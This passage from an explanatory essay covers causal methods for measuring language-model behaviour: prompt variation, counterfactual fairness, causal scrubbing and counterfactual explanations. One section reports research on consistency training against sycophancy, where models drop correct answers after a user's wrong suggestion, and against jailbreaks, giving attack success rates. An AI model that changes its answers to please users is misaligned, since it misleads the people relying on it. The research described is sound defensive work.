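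Spreading a fixed number of runs over more prompts can therefore make a measurement more accurate. When Gan and colleagues measured bias with 200 runs per model, using one prompt template gave an average error of 10.63 percentage points, while spreading the runs at random over many templates gave 1.86. Their templates also varied the task and the role assigned to the model, so varying the wording alone would probably reduce the error less. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that when models act as judges, paraphrasing their instructions can reverse the ranking of the models being judged, and that combining several prompts makes the verdicts more stable.

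Wording is sometimes a small source of error. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings, it contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge model contributed 43.8%. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (2025), a study of how language models use applicants' social background in college admissions, found a variance of at most 0.06 between prompt wordings, compared with 0.14 to 0.54 between colleges. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the largest source of error before spending the rest of the budget.

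Counterfactual pairs also remove part of the problem. If both versions use the same instructions, a wording that raises every score by one point doesn't change the difference between them. The wording can still change the attribute's effect. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tested this for demographic descriptions of people in moral dilemmas. The descriptions shifted models' decisions against the person described more often than in their favour. This held in 16 of the 18 combinations of six models and three new wordings of the question, although the size of the bias varied.

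Varying the instructions leaves the words that express the attribute unchanged. If every prompt calls the reference person "white", the effect of that odd word choice remains in the average however many ways we phrase the question. To average it out, we would also have to vary how the prompts convey race, for example by using names in some and explicit descriptions in others.

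## When is a model invariant to an attribute?

Some requirements concern every single input instead of an average. A bank may have to show that no applicant would have received a different decision under another name. The bank's model would have to meet the condition that Veitch and colleagues call *counterfactual invariance*:

```
f(a, B) = f(a′, B)   for all values a and a′ and almost every B
```

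"Almost every" permits exceptions only among inputs that have zero probability of occurring.

Opposite effects can cancel in an average, as in earlier examples, and can also leave the distribution of scores unchanged. Suppose a model scores each answer 1 or 0, and the dataset contains only a recipe and a refusal.

| | Score if polite | Score if impolite | Effect of politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1 | 0 | +1 |
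| Refusal | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The average effect is zero, and the polite and impolite versions have the same distribution of scores, so comparing the two groups would not reveal any effect. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) uses a similar example, and its algebra shows that equal distributions don't determine how many individual decisions change. If a bank's model approves 90% of applications under male names and 90% under female names, changing the name could alter between 0% and 20% of the decisions. If it approves 50% under both, changing the name could alter all of them.

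An experimenter who has counterfactual pairs can count how many produce different outputs. A single difference disproves invariance, but finding none in a finite sample doesn't prove it. If the outputs match in all 300 of a random sample of pairs, the share of all pairs whose outputs differ could plausibly still be as high as 1%. Language models whose outputs change with any rewording will fail the strict definition, so it is more practical to test whether changing the attribute alters the output more often than rewording alone does.

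### Signs of invariance in ordinary data

Pairs of texts that differ only in one attribute can be hard to make. Veitch and colleagues give the example of automatically changing a document's sentiment. They therefore ask what an invariant model's outputs would look like in an ordinary dataset, which has only one version of each text. The answer depends on whether the text causes the label that the model predicts or the label causes the text.

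In one of their examples, a model reads a product review and predicts whether shoppers will vote it helpful. Shoppers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. The attribute is the review's sentiment. Suppose that people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothes, and that book buyers also give more helpful votes. Cheerful reviews will then have more votes even if cheerfulness itself earns none, and a model trained on these data will tend to favour it. An invariant model would use only the parts of the text that sentiment does not influence. Veitch and colleagues assume that these parts are unrelated to sentiment in the data, in which case the model's predictions must be unrelated to it too. (The assumption fails if the text reveals the type of product, since book reviews are more cheerful. Enforcing the condition then discards more information than necessary.)

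In the other example, a model reads a film review and predicts the reviewer's star rating. The review explains the rating, so the label causes the text. The attribute is the film's genre, and replacing the comedy actor Adam Sandler with the romance actor Hugh Grant should not change the prediction. But fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings than fans of horror. Suppose 80% of the romantic comedies and 50% of the horror films have good ratings. A model that predicted every rating correctly without using genre would predict good ratings in the same proportions. Its predictions would be related to genre overall, but not among films with the same rating.

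If X is the text, A the attribute, Y the label and ⊥ means "is independent of", an invariant model satisfies

```
text causes label:   f(X) ⊥ A
label causes text:   f(X) ⊥ A | Y
```

The condition for helpfulness assumes that the attribute and the label are associated through a common cause. If the association comes from how someone selected the texts, and the parts of the texts influenced by sentiment add nothing to the prediction, the condition for film ratings applies instead.

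Developers can train a model towards either condition by penalising differences between its output distributions at different values of the attribute. Veitch and colleagues tried this with BERT, training it to predict the scores of Amazon clothing reviews. They altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a code correlated with the score. With the penalty that matched the causal structure, changing the code flipped as few as 1.4% of predictions, compared with at least 2.8% with the other penalty. In a test where they swapped positive and negative adjectives, the wrong penalty made the model *more* sensitive to sentiment.

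Meeting the right condition does not prove invariance, because both conditions concern distributions. For example, the model that reverses its scores for the recipe and the refusal satisfies f(X) ⊥ A if tone is random. An effect can also go undetected if the data lack some values of the attribute, or if an omitted variable influences both the attribute and the text. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how many of a yes-or-no model's outputs could change. Veitch and colleagues found that the penalties reduced flips in their experiments, but they needed changed copies of the reviews to measure this.

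### Links to definitions of fairness

Invariance to a protected attribute, such as sex, is called *counterfactual fairness*. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as invariance under counterfactual interventions on protected attributes and attributes it to a 2017 paper by Kusner and colleagues.

The two observable conditions are also well-known definitions of fairness. A lender satisfies *demographic parity*, f(X) ⊥ A, if it approves the same share of men and women. It satisfies *equalised odds*, f(X) ⊥ A | Y, if it approves the same share of men and women among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. The two generally conflict when repayment rates differ between groups. Veitch and colleagues show that counterfactual fairness implies one or the other, depending on the causal structure. The reverse does not hold, since a lender can approve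 equal shares of men and women even if many of its decisions would change had the applicant's sex been different.

Counterfactual fairness also depends on what else may change with the attribute. Without its bonus for men, the earlier hiring model is invariant to gender if experience stays fixed, but not if experience changes too. Fawkes and Evans let all consequences of the attribute change. They prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is then invariant only if it uses nothing that the attribute influences. The exceptions need a coincidence, such as an attribute that always adds exactly two to a count when the model uses only whether that count is odd or even. If gender influences every recorded fact about an applicant, almost the only way to be counterfactually fair is to give everyone the same score.

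### Averaging over a group of transformations

Averaging a model's outputs over all versions of an input can make the model exactly invariant. In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) analyse this for transformations that form a *group*, such as the rotations of an image. A group includes a transformation that changes nothing, the combination of any two members, and, for each member, one that undoes it.

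The simplest useful group has two members, one that does nothing and a swap t that restores the input when applied twice, so t(t(x)) = x. If f̄ is the average over the group, then

```
f̄(x)    = ½·[f(x) + f(t(x))]
f̄(t(x)) = ½·[f(t(x)) + f(t(t(x)))] = ½·[f(t(x)) + f(x)] = f̄(x)
```

An input and its swapped version get the same averaged output for any model f. Flipping a two-valued column is such a swap, so Arévalo and Oliva's averaged predictions do not depend directly on the protected attribute.

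*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) proves that averaging the factual and counterfactual predictions, weighted by the probabilities of the attribute's values, gives the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor, provided the original predictor is the best possible one. But if related columns should change with the attribute, this requires the true counterfactual record, which nobody observes.

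Most text rewrites do not form a group because rewriting back does not restore the original. Texts with different typing errors may all become the same clean text, from which the errors cannot be recovered. In Reber and colleagues' example, a misspelled film review scored −7.6 and its two successive rewrites scored −5.6 each. Averaging the original with the first rewrite gives −6.6, but averaging the two rewrites gives −5.6. The averages differ by a point even though the attribute had no effect on this review's score.

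### What does a model learn from changed copies?

Averaging requires a run of the model on every version of each new input. Developers more often add changed copies to the training data, which is called *data augmentation*. Chen and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising the training loss averaged over the group. If an input and its changed versions are equally likely in the data, averaging any function over the versions keeps its mean and reduces its variance:

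```
Var[f(X)] = Var[f̄(X)] + average variance of f among versions of one input
```

Lower variance helps a model learn from limited data. But if some versions are more common than others, averaging also introduces bias, which can outweigh the benefit. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) also analyses augmentation with groups, but notes that its results extend to transformations that do not form a group. Either way, training on copies encourages invariance but does not guarantee it for new inputs.

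What the model learns to ignore depends on how the copies differ. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied networks that turn an image into a *representation*, a list of numbers for later use. They call the properties that always stay the same between versions *content* and those that may change *style*. If g is the network and x and x̃ are two versions of an image, training minimises

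```
average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖²  −  H(g(x))
```

The first term is small when the two versions have similar representations. H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the representations of all images are. Without it, the network could give every image the same representation. von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the minimum retains all of the content and none of the style, though possibly in a re-encoded form. They assume that

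- content and style determine the image through a smooth function, and the image determines both of them;
- practically every combination of content and style can occur, which is a form of overlap;
- the transformations never change the content;
- each style property has some chance of changing, and can move to any value near its current one;
- the representation has as many numbers as there are content properties.

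Content may influence style, but not the reverse. The proof also requires unlimited data and training that finds the best solution.

They then tested the approach on computer-generated scenes with seven kinds of object. When they changed the colours in the description of a scene and rendered it again, a simple classifier could always identify the object from the representation. When they distorted the colours of the finished image instead, the classifier succeeded only 42% of the time. With small random crops it succeeded 14% of the time, which is no better than chance. Cropping had left the background colour unchanged, and the representation encoded that colour instead of the object. When they combined cropping with colour distortion, the classifier succeeded 100% of the time.

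The choice of transformations determines what counts as content. If a language model shortens every text it makes less polite, a network trained to treat the original and rewritten texts alike will learn to ignore length as well as politeness.

### Consistency training in language models

Language models often change a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, a tendency called *sycophancy*. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training language models to be self-consistent, treats this as a failure of invariance to the user's stated preference. *Consistency training* tries to produce the invariance directly:

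1. Ask the model a plain question and record its answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user likes answer A.
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the question with the cue.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with one that matches the model's internal activations on the text that both prompts end with. The two methods worked about equally well against sycophancy. With activation matching, a small Gemma 2 model resisted 64% of wrong suggestions, up from 49%.

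The methods differed more on *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request so the model won't refuse it. On one benchmark, matching answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. After matching answers, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time and the model answered 75.5% of the harmless requests, averaged over two benchmarks of each kind. After matching activations, jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time and the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests.

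The training uses the model's own answers as targets, so it cannot correct them. Irpan and colleagues used only harmful requests that the model refused when they were undisguised, because training on the others could have made it consistently unsafe. *Position* also cites experiments in which consistency training amplified sycophancy.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested four versions of consistency training on multiple-choice questions with cues such as "I believe the answer is B". Before the training, Llama 3.1 abandoned 55.5% of the answers it knew when the cue was wrong. Afterwards it abandoned between 4.2% and 35.0%, depending on the version. For five types of cue that were not in the training data, the share fell from 42.1% to between 18.8% and 34.8% with three of the versions and did not fall with the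 fourth.

They also varied the cue's position and whether it was correct. The middle columns of the table show how often Llama followed a cue before and after training, on questions it got wrong without one. The last two columns show the proportion by which training reduced its following of wrong cues.

| What the training matches | Follows a correct cue | Follows a wrong cue | Removed, cue first | Removed, cue last |
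|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% | 72.0% | −20.7% |
| Activations | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% | 92.5% | 7.1% |
| Attention patterns | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% | 92.0% | 5.4% |
| How often it gives the cued answer | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% | 97.3% | 61.5% |

Every cue in the training data came before the question. Three of the four methods did little or nothing to reduce the influence of a cue at the end of the prompt, and answer-matching made the model follow it more often. These models had become less sensitive only to cues that came before the question. Placing cues at several positions during training made answer-matching work for cues at the end too, but halved its benefit for Llama when the cue came first.

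Gupta and colleagues stress that correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This follows from the aim of the training, since a model that ignores the cue gives the same answer with and without it. The models may not have lost any judgement, because they could not answer these questions on their own and, even before training, followed correct cues only slightly more often than wrong ones. They did lose the benefit of a user who knows the answer.

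Gupta and colleagues also tried training targets that depended on whether the cue was right. Correct cues kept more influence, but so did wrong ones. The researchers point to a different approach, in which developers reward correct answers and make the cue right half the time. Models trained this way reportedly still perform well when the cue is right.

### When should a model respond to the attribute?

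A user's opinion and other attributes can carry information about the right answer. In Veitch and colleagues' helpfulness example, enthusiasm may lead a reviewer to write a longer and more detailed review, which helps readers. A model that is invariant to sentiment cannot use this extra detail. Veitch and colleagues prove that invariance excludes such information even if it would improve predictions in every setting where the model might be used.

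In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that research on fairness in language models has largely overlooked cases where groups should be treated differently. Of the 37 benchmarks they reviewed, 32 assume that a fair model treats all groups alike. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions, and for half of the questions the correct answer distinguishes between groups. One question asks which headgear an American shop with a no-hats rule may forbid a job applicant to wear. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religion.

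The main score is the share of correct answers on the half of the questions where the correct answer distinguishes between groups. A model that always says the groups are equal scores 0, and random guessing scores one third. A second score falls when a model distinguishes between groups where it should not. Tests on ten models showed that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising relevant differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) agrees that identical treatment can lead to factual errors, but disputes that low scores show a lack of ability. Its proposed explanation is that models answer an easier question about fairness instead of the one they were asked.

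Four of Wang and colleagues' eight sets rest on values rather than facts, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. People may reject those values, so two auditors could disagree about whether the same model response is right.

An attribute's effect on a model's output is a fault only to the extent that it differs from the effect the attribute should have. In CEBaB's restaurant reviews, better service raised BERT's predicted ratings by 1.42 stars and readers' ratings by 0.98. If the aim is to predict readers' ratings, BERT's effect is off by 0.44 stars, while that of a model invariant to service would be off by 0.98.

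## How is the same reasoning used inside the network?

Experimenters can run a similar test on one part of a neural network. A network processes an input in steps, and at each step its components produce numbers called *activations*, which later components use as inputs. A claim about what a component records implies that certain activations are interchangeable.

Suppose a network takes two whole numbers and answers whether their sum is odd or even. We suspect that one component, P, records only whether the first number is even. If so, P's activation for 4 should work as well as its activation for 10. To test this, we run the network on (10, 7) but replace P's activation with the one it had on (4, 2). The answer should still be "odd". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls this an *interchange intervention*, meaning that part of a network is fixed to the value it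 would have on a different input.

In the tests so far, the experimenter changed an attribute and kept the rest of the input. Here we keep the claimed feature, evenness, and change everything else about the number. Let h(a, B) be the component's activation for an input with feature value a and rest B, and let f(x, h) be the network's output for input x when the component has activation h. If a and B describe x, the claim is

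```
f(x, h(a,B′)) = f(x, h(a,B))   for every B′
```

This is the invariance condition of the previous section, but the component should now be invariant to everything except one feature, so the predicted difference is zero. The swap is exact because the experimenter copies numbers instead of rewriting a text.

### What should replace an activation?

To show that a component does not matter for some behaviour, researchers *ablate* it, replacing its activation with something uninformative. *Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0, *mean ablation* sets it to its average over a dataset, and *resampling ablation* sets it to the component's activation on another input, drawn at random.

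*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues for resampling. The claim under test is usually that the component's activation carries no information that matters for the task, not that the network would work without the component. Resampling keeps the usual range of activations and only breaks their connection to the input.

For example, suppose an activation is −1 for half of all inputs and +1 for the other half, and the next step squares it. The square is always 1, so the sign makes no difference. Resampling correctly leaves the output unchanged. Mean ablation sets the activation to 0, so the square becomes 0, a value that the rest of the network has never received. If E is the average over the dataset, the two methods compute

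```
mean ablation:        f(x, E[h])
resampling ablation:  E[f(x, h)]
```

Resampling averages outputs, as a partial dependence plot does, while mean ablation averages the activations first.

### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Most hypotheses about a network involve several components. *Causal scrubbing* tests such a hypothesis by making all the swaps it permits at once. In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether at least one of these conditions holds. Component C and the third number are irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the procedure could go as follows:

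1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps, and match each step to a component.
2. Start near the output. D's condition is true for (5, 6, 7), so draw another input for which it is true, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For (8, 0, 4), A's condition is true and B's is false. Draw a separate input for each that agrees on this, such as (4, 9, 1) for A and (7, 2, 6) for B. Take C's activation from any input.
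4. Only the first number should matter to A, so replace the other two numbers it receives with those of a random input. Do the same for B, keeping the second number.
5. Compute D from these activations, and compare the network's output with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).
6. Repeat this for many inputs and average the *loss*, a measure of the network's error.

The result is the share of the network's performance that survives:

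```
recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)
```

The shuffled loss is the network's loss when we randomly reassign the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means the swaps did not increase the loss on average.

Redwood Research applied this to a small network that decides whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The basic hypothesis was that two components check whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. Adding a more detailed account of the first two components gave a score of 88%, adding one of the third gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

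The second test was on *induction*, in which a language model that has read "A B" predicts B after the next A. A simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35%. Redwood Research raised this to 86%, partly by letting the model compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

It is hard to tell whether 72% or 86% is good. One of the researchers later admitted not knowing what these numbers mean. The group gave up interpretability research a few months later, partly because of the results of this work.

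### Cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that moves through a maze towards a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and when the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to that corner instead.

About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at them and found eleven that seemed to track the cheese. If these channels record only where the cheese is, their activations should be interchangeable between any two mazes with the cheese in the same place.

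They tested this in 200 mazes at the square where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. Swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the network's most likely move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 11% works like a rewording baseline, because those swaps change the source maze's walls but not the cheese's position. Since it isn't zero, the channels must also carry some information about other things.

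A second measurement covered every free square in 30 mazes and included eleven other channels, chosen at random, as a control. The table shows how much the probabilities of the network's moves changed on average.

| Replaced channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven that seem to track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location mattered only for the first group, as the hypothesis predicts. But swaps that preserved the location still caused 70% as much change as swaps that didn't. Mini and colleagues call this result somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the moves, which would raise both figures in the top row.

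The swaps with the cheese elsewhere do not use counterfactual pairs, because the two mazes also have different walls. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues used proper pairs by running the network on the same maze with and without the cheese and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Subtracting this difference from the activations while the network was running made it much less likely to head for the cheese, and it often behaved as if there were none. Adding the difference had no effect, so it cannot be used to both increase and decrease how strongly the cheese attracts the network.

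### When does a simple algorithm describe a network?

Causal scrubbing only makes swaps that should not change the output. Interchange interventions can also test predicted changes. If we run the parity network on (10, 7) with P's activation from (3, 2), its output should change from "odd" to "even", because 3 + 7 is even.

The theory of *causal abstraction* uses both kinds of prediction to define when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. Roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as the corresponding swap in the network. Few descriptions are perfect, so researchers also measure how often the algorithm's and the network's outputs agree after a swap.

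Predicted changes matter because a hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing by treating every detail of the input as relevant at every step. Such a hypothesis permits no swaps, so it scores 100%.

Geiger and colleagues show that causal scrubbing, ablation and many other methods are special cases of this theory. Estimating how a real-world concept affects a model's output is also a special case, in which the algorithm has only two variables, the input and the output. Comparing a counterfactual pair of prompts is therefore the same kind of experiment as swapping activations, but at a different point in the computation.

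### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

Errors can cancel in the average loss, just as opposite effects of an attribute can cancel. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) gives the example of a program that should add up a list of numbers but always returns a total that is 2 too high. The last number is either +1 or −1. Under the false hypothesis that the program ignores this number, causal scrubbing replaces it at random.

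| Last number | Replacement | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The average error stays at 2, so the false hypothesis scores 100%. The article recommends looking at individual inputs, which would reveal the mistake. A reply to it defends the average, arguing that researchers often want to explain only why a model performs well overall. Comparing input by input would also penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise.

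An incomplete hypothesis can also pass. Some networks use a rule of thumb and have other components that suppress it where it does not apply. If the rule applies to every input in the dataset, these components only worsen performance on that dataset. A hypothesis that leaves them out will overestimate how much the rule contributes, which can hide that the hypothesis is missing something else. Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add details to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes.

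When Mini and colleagues edited the eleven channels in the maze network to indicate a chosen square, the network often went towards it, but moving the real cheese there worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Swapping the eleven channels tests what they record, but it can't show whether other parts of the network record it too.

### Combinations that never occur

Each swapped activation comes from a real input, but the combination might not occur on any real input. Testing the most detailed hypothesis about brackets mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. Such combinations can bias the score in either direction. Critics raise the same objection to marginal averaging over table columns.

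A correct hypothesis may score too low because later components receive contradictory information. For example, Mini and colleagues apparently drew a separate source maze for each channel in their second measurement. The cheese was in a random place in each maze, so the eleven channels could indicate eleven different locations at once.

A wrong hypothesis may score too high because drawing activations independently can reduce noise. Suppose two activations are always equal, either both −1 or both +1 with equal probability, and their sum only disturbs the rest of the network. The sum has a variance of 4. If a hypothesis wrongly treats the activations as independent, we draw them from different inputs, which lowers the variance to 2 and may improve the network's performance.

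Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish a component that detects one feature from a component that detects another if the two features always occur together in the dataset. The cheese was always near the corner in the training mazes, so using only similar mazes would have made it hard to tell a channel that tracks the cheese from one that tracks the corner. Mini and colleagues could tell them apart because they placed the cheese elsewhere.

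Detailed hypotheses have a version of the overlap problem. If a component supposedly records a particular name at five positions in a text, the dataset may contain no other text that matches at all five. Continuous features cause a similar problem because the standard procedure accepts only exact matches.

### Why use mean ablation anyway?

Despite the arguments for resampling, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights (the strengths of the connections between components) to be zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected components, that could still do the task with every other component fixed at its average activation.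 These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". Activations with supposedly the same meaning should be interchangeable, but this held only for some tasks. The circuit should also still work when activations outside it are replaced with any that occur in the training data. Early experiments showed that this was much harder to achieve than making the circuit work when they are replaced with their average.

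They argue that the weaker test does little harm. An unusual average matters only if the circuit depends on the components assumed to be irrelevant. In that case, it should usually lower performance and make the circuit look less adequate than it is. They also checked that ablating the circuit itself ruins the model's performance on the task.

The argument is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance. But Gao and colleagues searched many possible circuits for small ones that perform well, and such a search could favour the rare cases in which a fixed average helps. The check on the circuit shows that the task depends on it, but not that the other components are irrelevant. Gao and colleagues themselves write that some form of causal scrubbing will ultimately be necessary.

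They had a stronger reason for rejecting *activation patching*, which swaps activations between the two prompts of a pair. In one task, a variable holds either a set or a string, and the model has to continue the code accordingly. The variable's name differs between pairs but not within a pair, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, although the model needs it to find the right variable. Any test with counterfactual pairs misses components that process only the unchanged part of the input, because their activations are the same in both versions.

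The Redwood researcher who doubted the percentages proposed judging explanations by their use, for instance in finding inputs on which a model fails. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits does well by this standard. It determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The average should shrink as the text gets longer, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

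## How are influential attributes found when they are not known in advance?

Making a counterfactual pair requires choosing an attribute first. But a rejected loan applicant may not know which part of the application mattered, and a developer who sees a strange answer may not know what in the prompt caused it. They want to know what would have to change for this particular output to be different, rather than how much a named attribute matters on average.

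Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose answering this with a *counterfactual explanation*, ideally the smallest change to the input that produces the desired output. In one of their examples, a bank rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved the loan at £45,000. To find such a change, they minimise

```
λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)
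```

Here x is the original input, x′ the changed one, y′ the desired output and d the distance between the two inputs. They raise λ until the output is close enough to y′.

Which change counts as smallest depends on the distance d, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features rarely have comparable scales. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the network predicted a below-average result. With an ordinary squared distance, the closest input with an average prediction was a white student with a grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9. After they scaled each feature by its spread, the closest was a white student with a grade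 average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

Both explanations change the student's race, which shows that the prediction depends on it. But race may still matter when an explanation leaves it unchanged, because each explanation describes only some of the things the output depends on. Wachter and colleagues therefore expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than individual explanations do.

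### One answer, several explanations

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines an explanation as a set of inputs for which changing all of them changes the decision, but changing only some does not. A decision can have several explanations. If a bank's system flags a card payment at a foreign casino, but would not have flagged one at a domestic casino or at another type of foreign business, then the country is one explanation and the type of business is another.

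We can see how this differs from an average effect by returning to the model that scores answers as 2·polite − 3·typos − polite·typos. Suppose a developer rejects every answer that scores below some cut-off. An impolite answer with typos scores −3, and the table shows what would get it accepted.

| Cut-off | Changes that get the answer accepted |
|---|---|
| −2.5 | Making it polite, or correcting the typos |
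| −1 | Correcting the typos |
| 1 | Doing both |

The average effects on the score are the same in every row, 1.7 points for politeness and 3.5 for correcting typos, so we can't use them to determine which change would rescue this answer. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the same objection to explaining decisions with importance weights such as Shapley values.

The explanations also don't show the average effects. With a cut-off of −2.5, changing either the tone or the typos makes this answer pass. But across the 1,000 answers in the dataset, changing the tone changes the decision for 30%, and changing the typos changes it for 50%.

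### When the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model may give different outputs for the same prompt. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), Goethals, Provost and Sedoc asked GPT-2 a hundred times for a "horrible" short story about a dog. Most of the stories had negative sentiment, but some were positive. Removing "horrible" raises the average sentiment above zero, but because sentiment also varies when the prompt stays the same, it would be wrong to say that the removal turns a negative story into a positive one.

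An explanation here has to refer to a score computed over many outputs and a threshold for that score. The user chooses both. Average sentiment may be suitable for stories, while for toxic language the share of toxic outputs is more useful, with a threshold close to zero. The search then goes as follows:

1. Run the prompt several times, classify the outputs and compute the score. Continue only if it is on the wrong side of the threshold.
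2. Replace each word in turn with underscores and compute the score again.
3. Record every word whose removal brings the score across the threshold.
4. Try combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, skipping any that contain an explanation already found.

Goethals and colleagues applied this to two small models, LLaMA 3.1 and OLMo 2. In one case study, the models continued news headlines, and a classifier labelled the articles as left, centre or right. A headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Trump to a debate gave right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs. For OLMo, hiding "Trump" reduced this to 0 of 10, but hiding the word "to" reduced it almost as much, to 1 of 10. "To" has no political content, so the underscores or the broken sentence probably caused the change.

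Ten runs are also very few. If a headline really gives right-leaning articles 60% of the time and hiding a word has no effect, the count will still fall below the threshold of five 17% of the time. A ten-word headline would produce one or two false explanations on average.

A rewording baseline was also useful in another case study, where models continued long story prompts and the search looked for whole sentences that made the continuations negative. Paraphrasing those sentences lowered OLMo's average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing itself, although about a third of the random choices included a sentence from an explanation.

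The search also finds nothing if a model leans one way whatever the prompt, since then no edit makes a difference.

### Chains of changes

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues look for influential concepts across a whole dataset. They have a model classify texts, then show it small batches from different predicted classes and ask which concepts distinguish them. For posts about illness, the concepts might be headache or sensitivity to light.

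The original texts contain only some combinations of concepts, so the model edits each text repeatedly. In a post about a headache that gets worse in the light, it might remove the sensitivity to light and later add a fever. After eleven rounds of edits, an algorithm uses the statistical dependencies among the concepts to infer a *causal graph*, a diagram whose arrows show which concepts directly influence one another and the prediction.

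To test the graphs, they predicted each model's classifications from the concepts with arrows pointing to the classification. These predictions were two to eight percentage points more accurate than predictions from other sets of concepts, across three models and three tasks. But a concept can predict a classification without causing it, so a more direct test would edit a concept that has no path to the prediction in the graph and check that the prediction stays the same.

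### Searching with an agent

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, leave the choice of edits to a language model that can run experiments. Their system, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. *Sample.* Run the model under study on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. *Screen.* Have another model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour.
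3. *Investigate.* Have an agent try 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, collect new responses and use the same question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
4. *Verify.* Have a judge model score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In their main example, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain an animation script containing this function:

```
randomNum(max, min) = floor(random · max) + min
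```

The random number is at least 0 and below 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The agent tried the following edits, among others.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
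| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |

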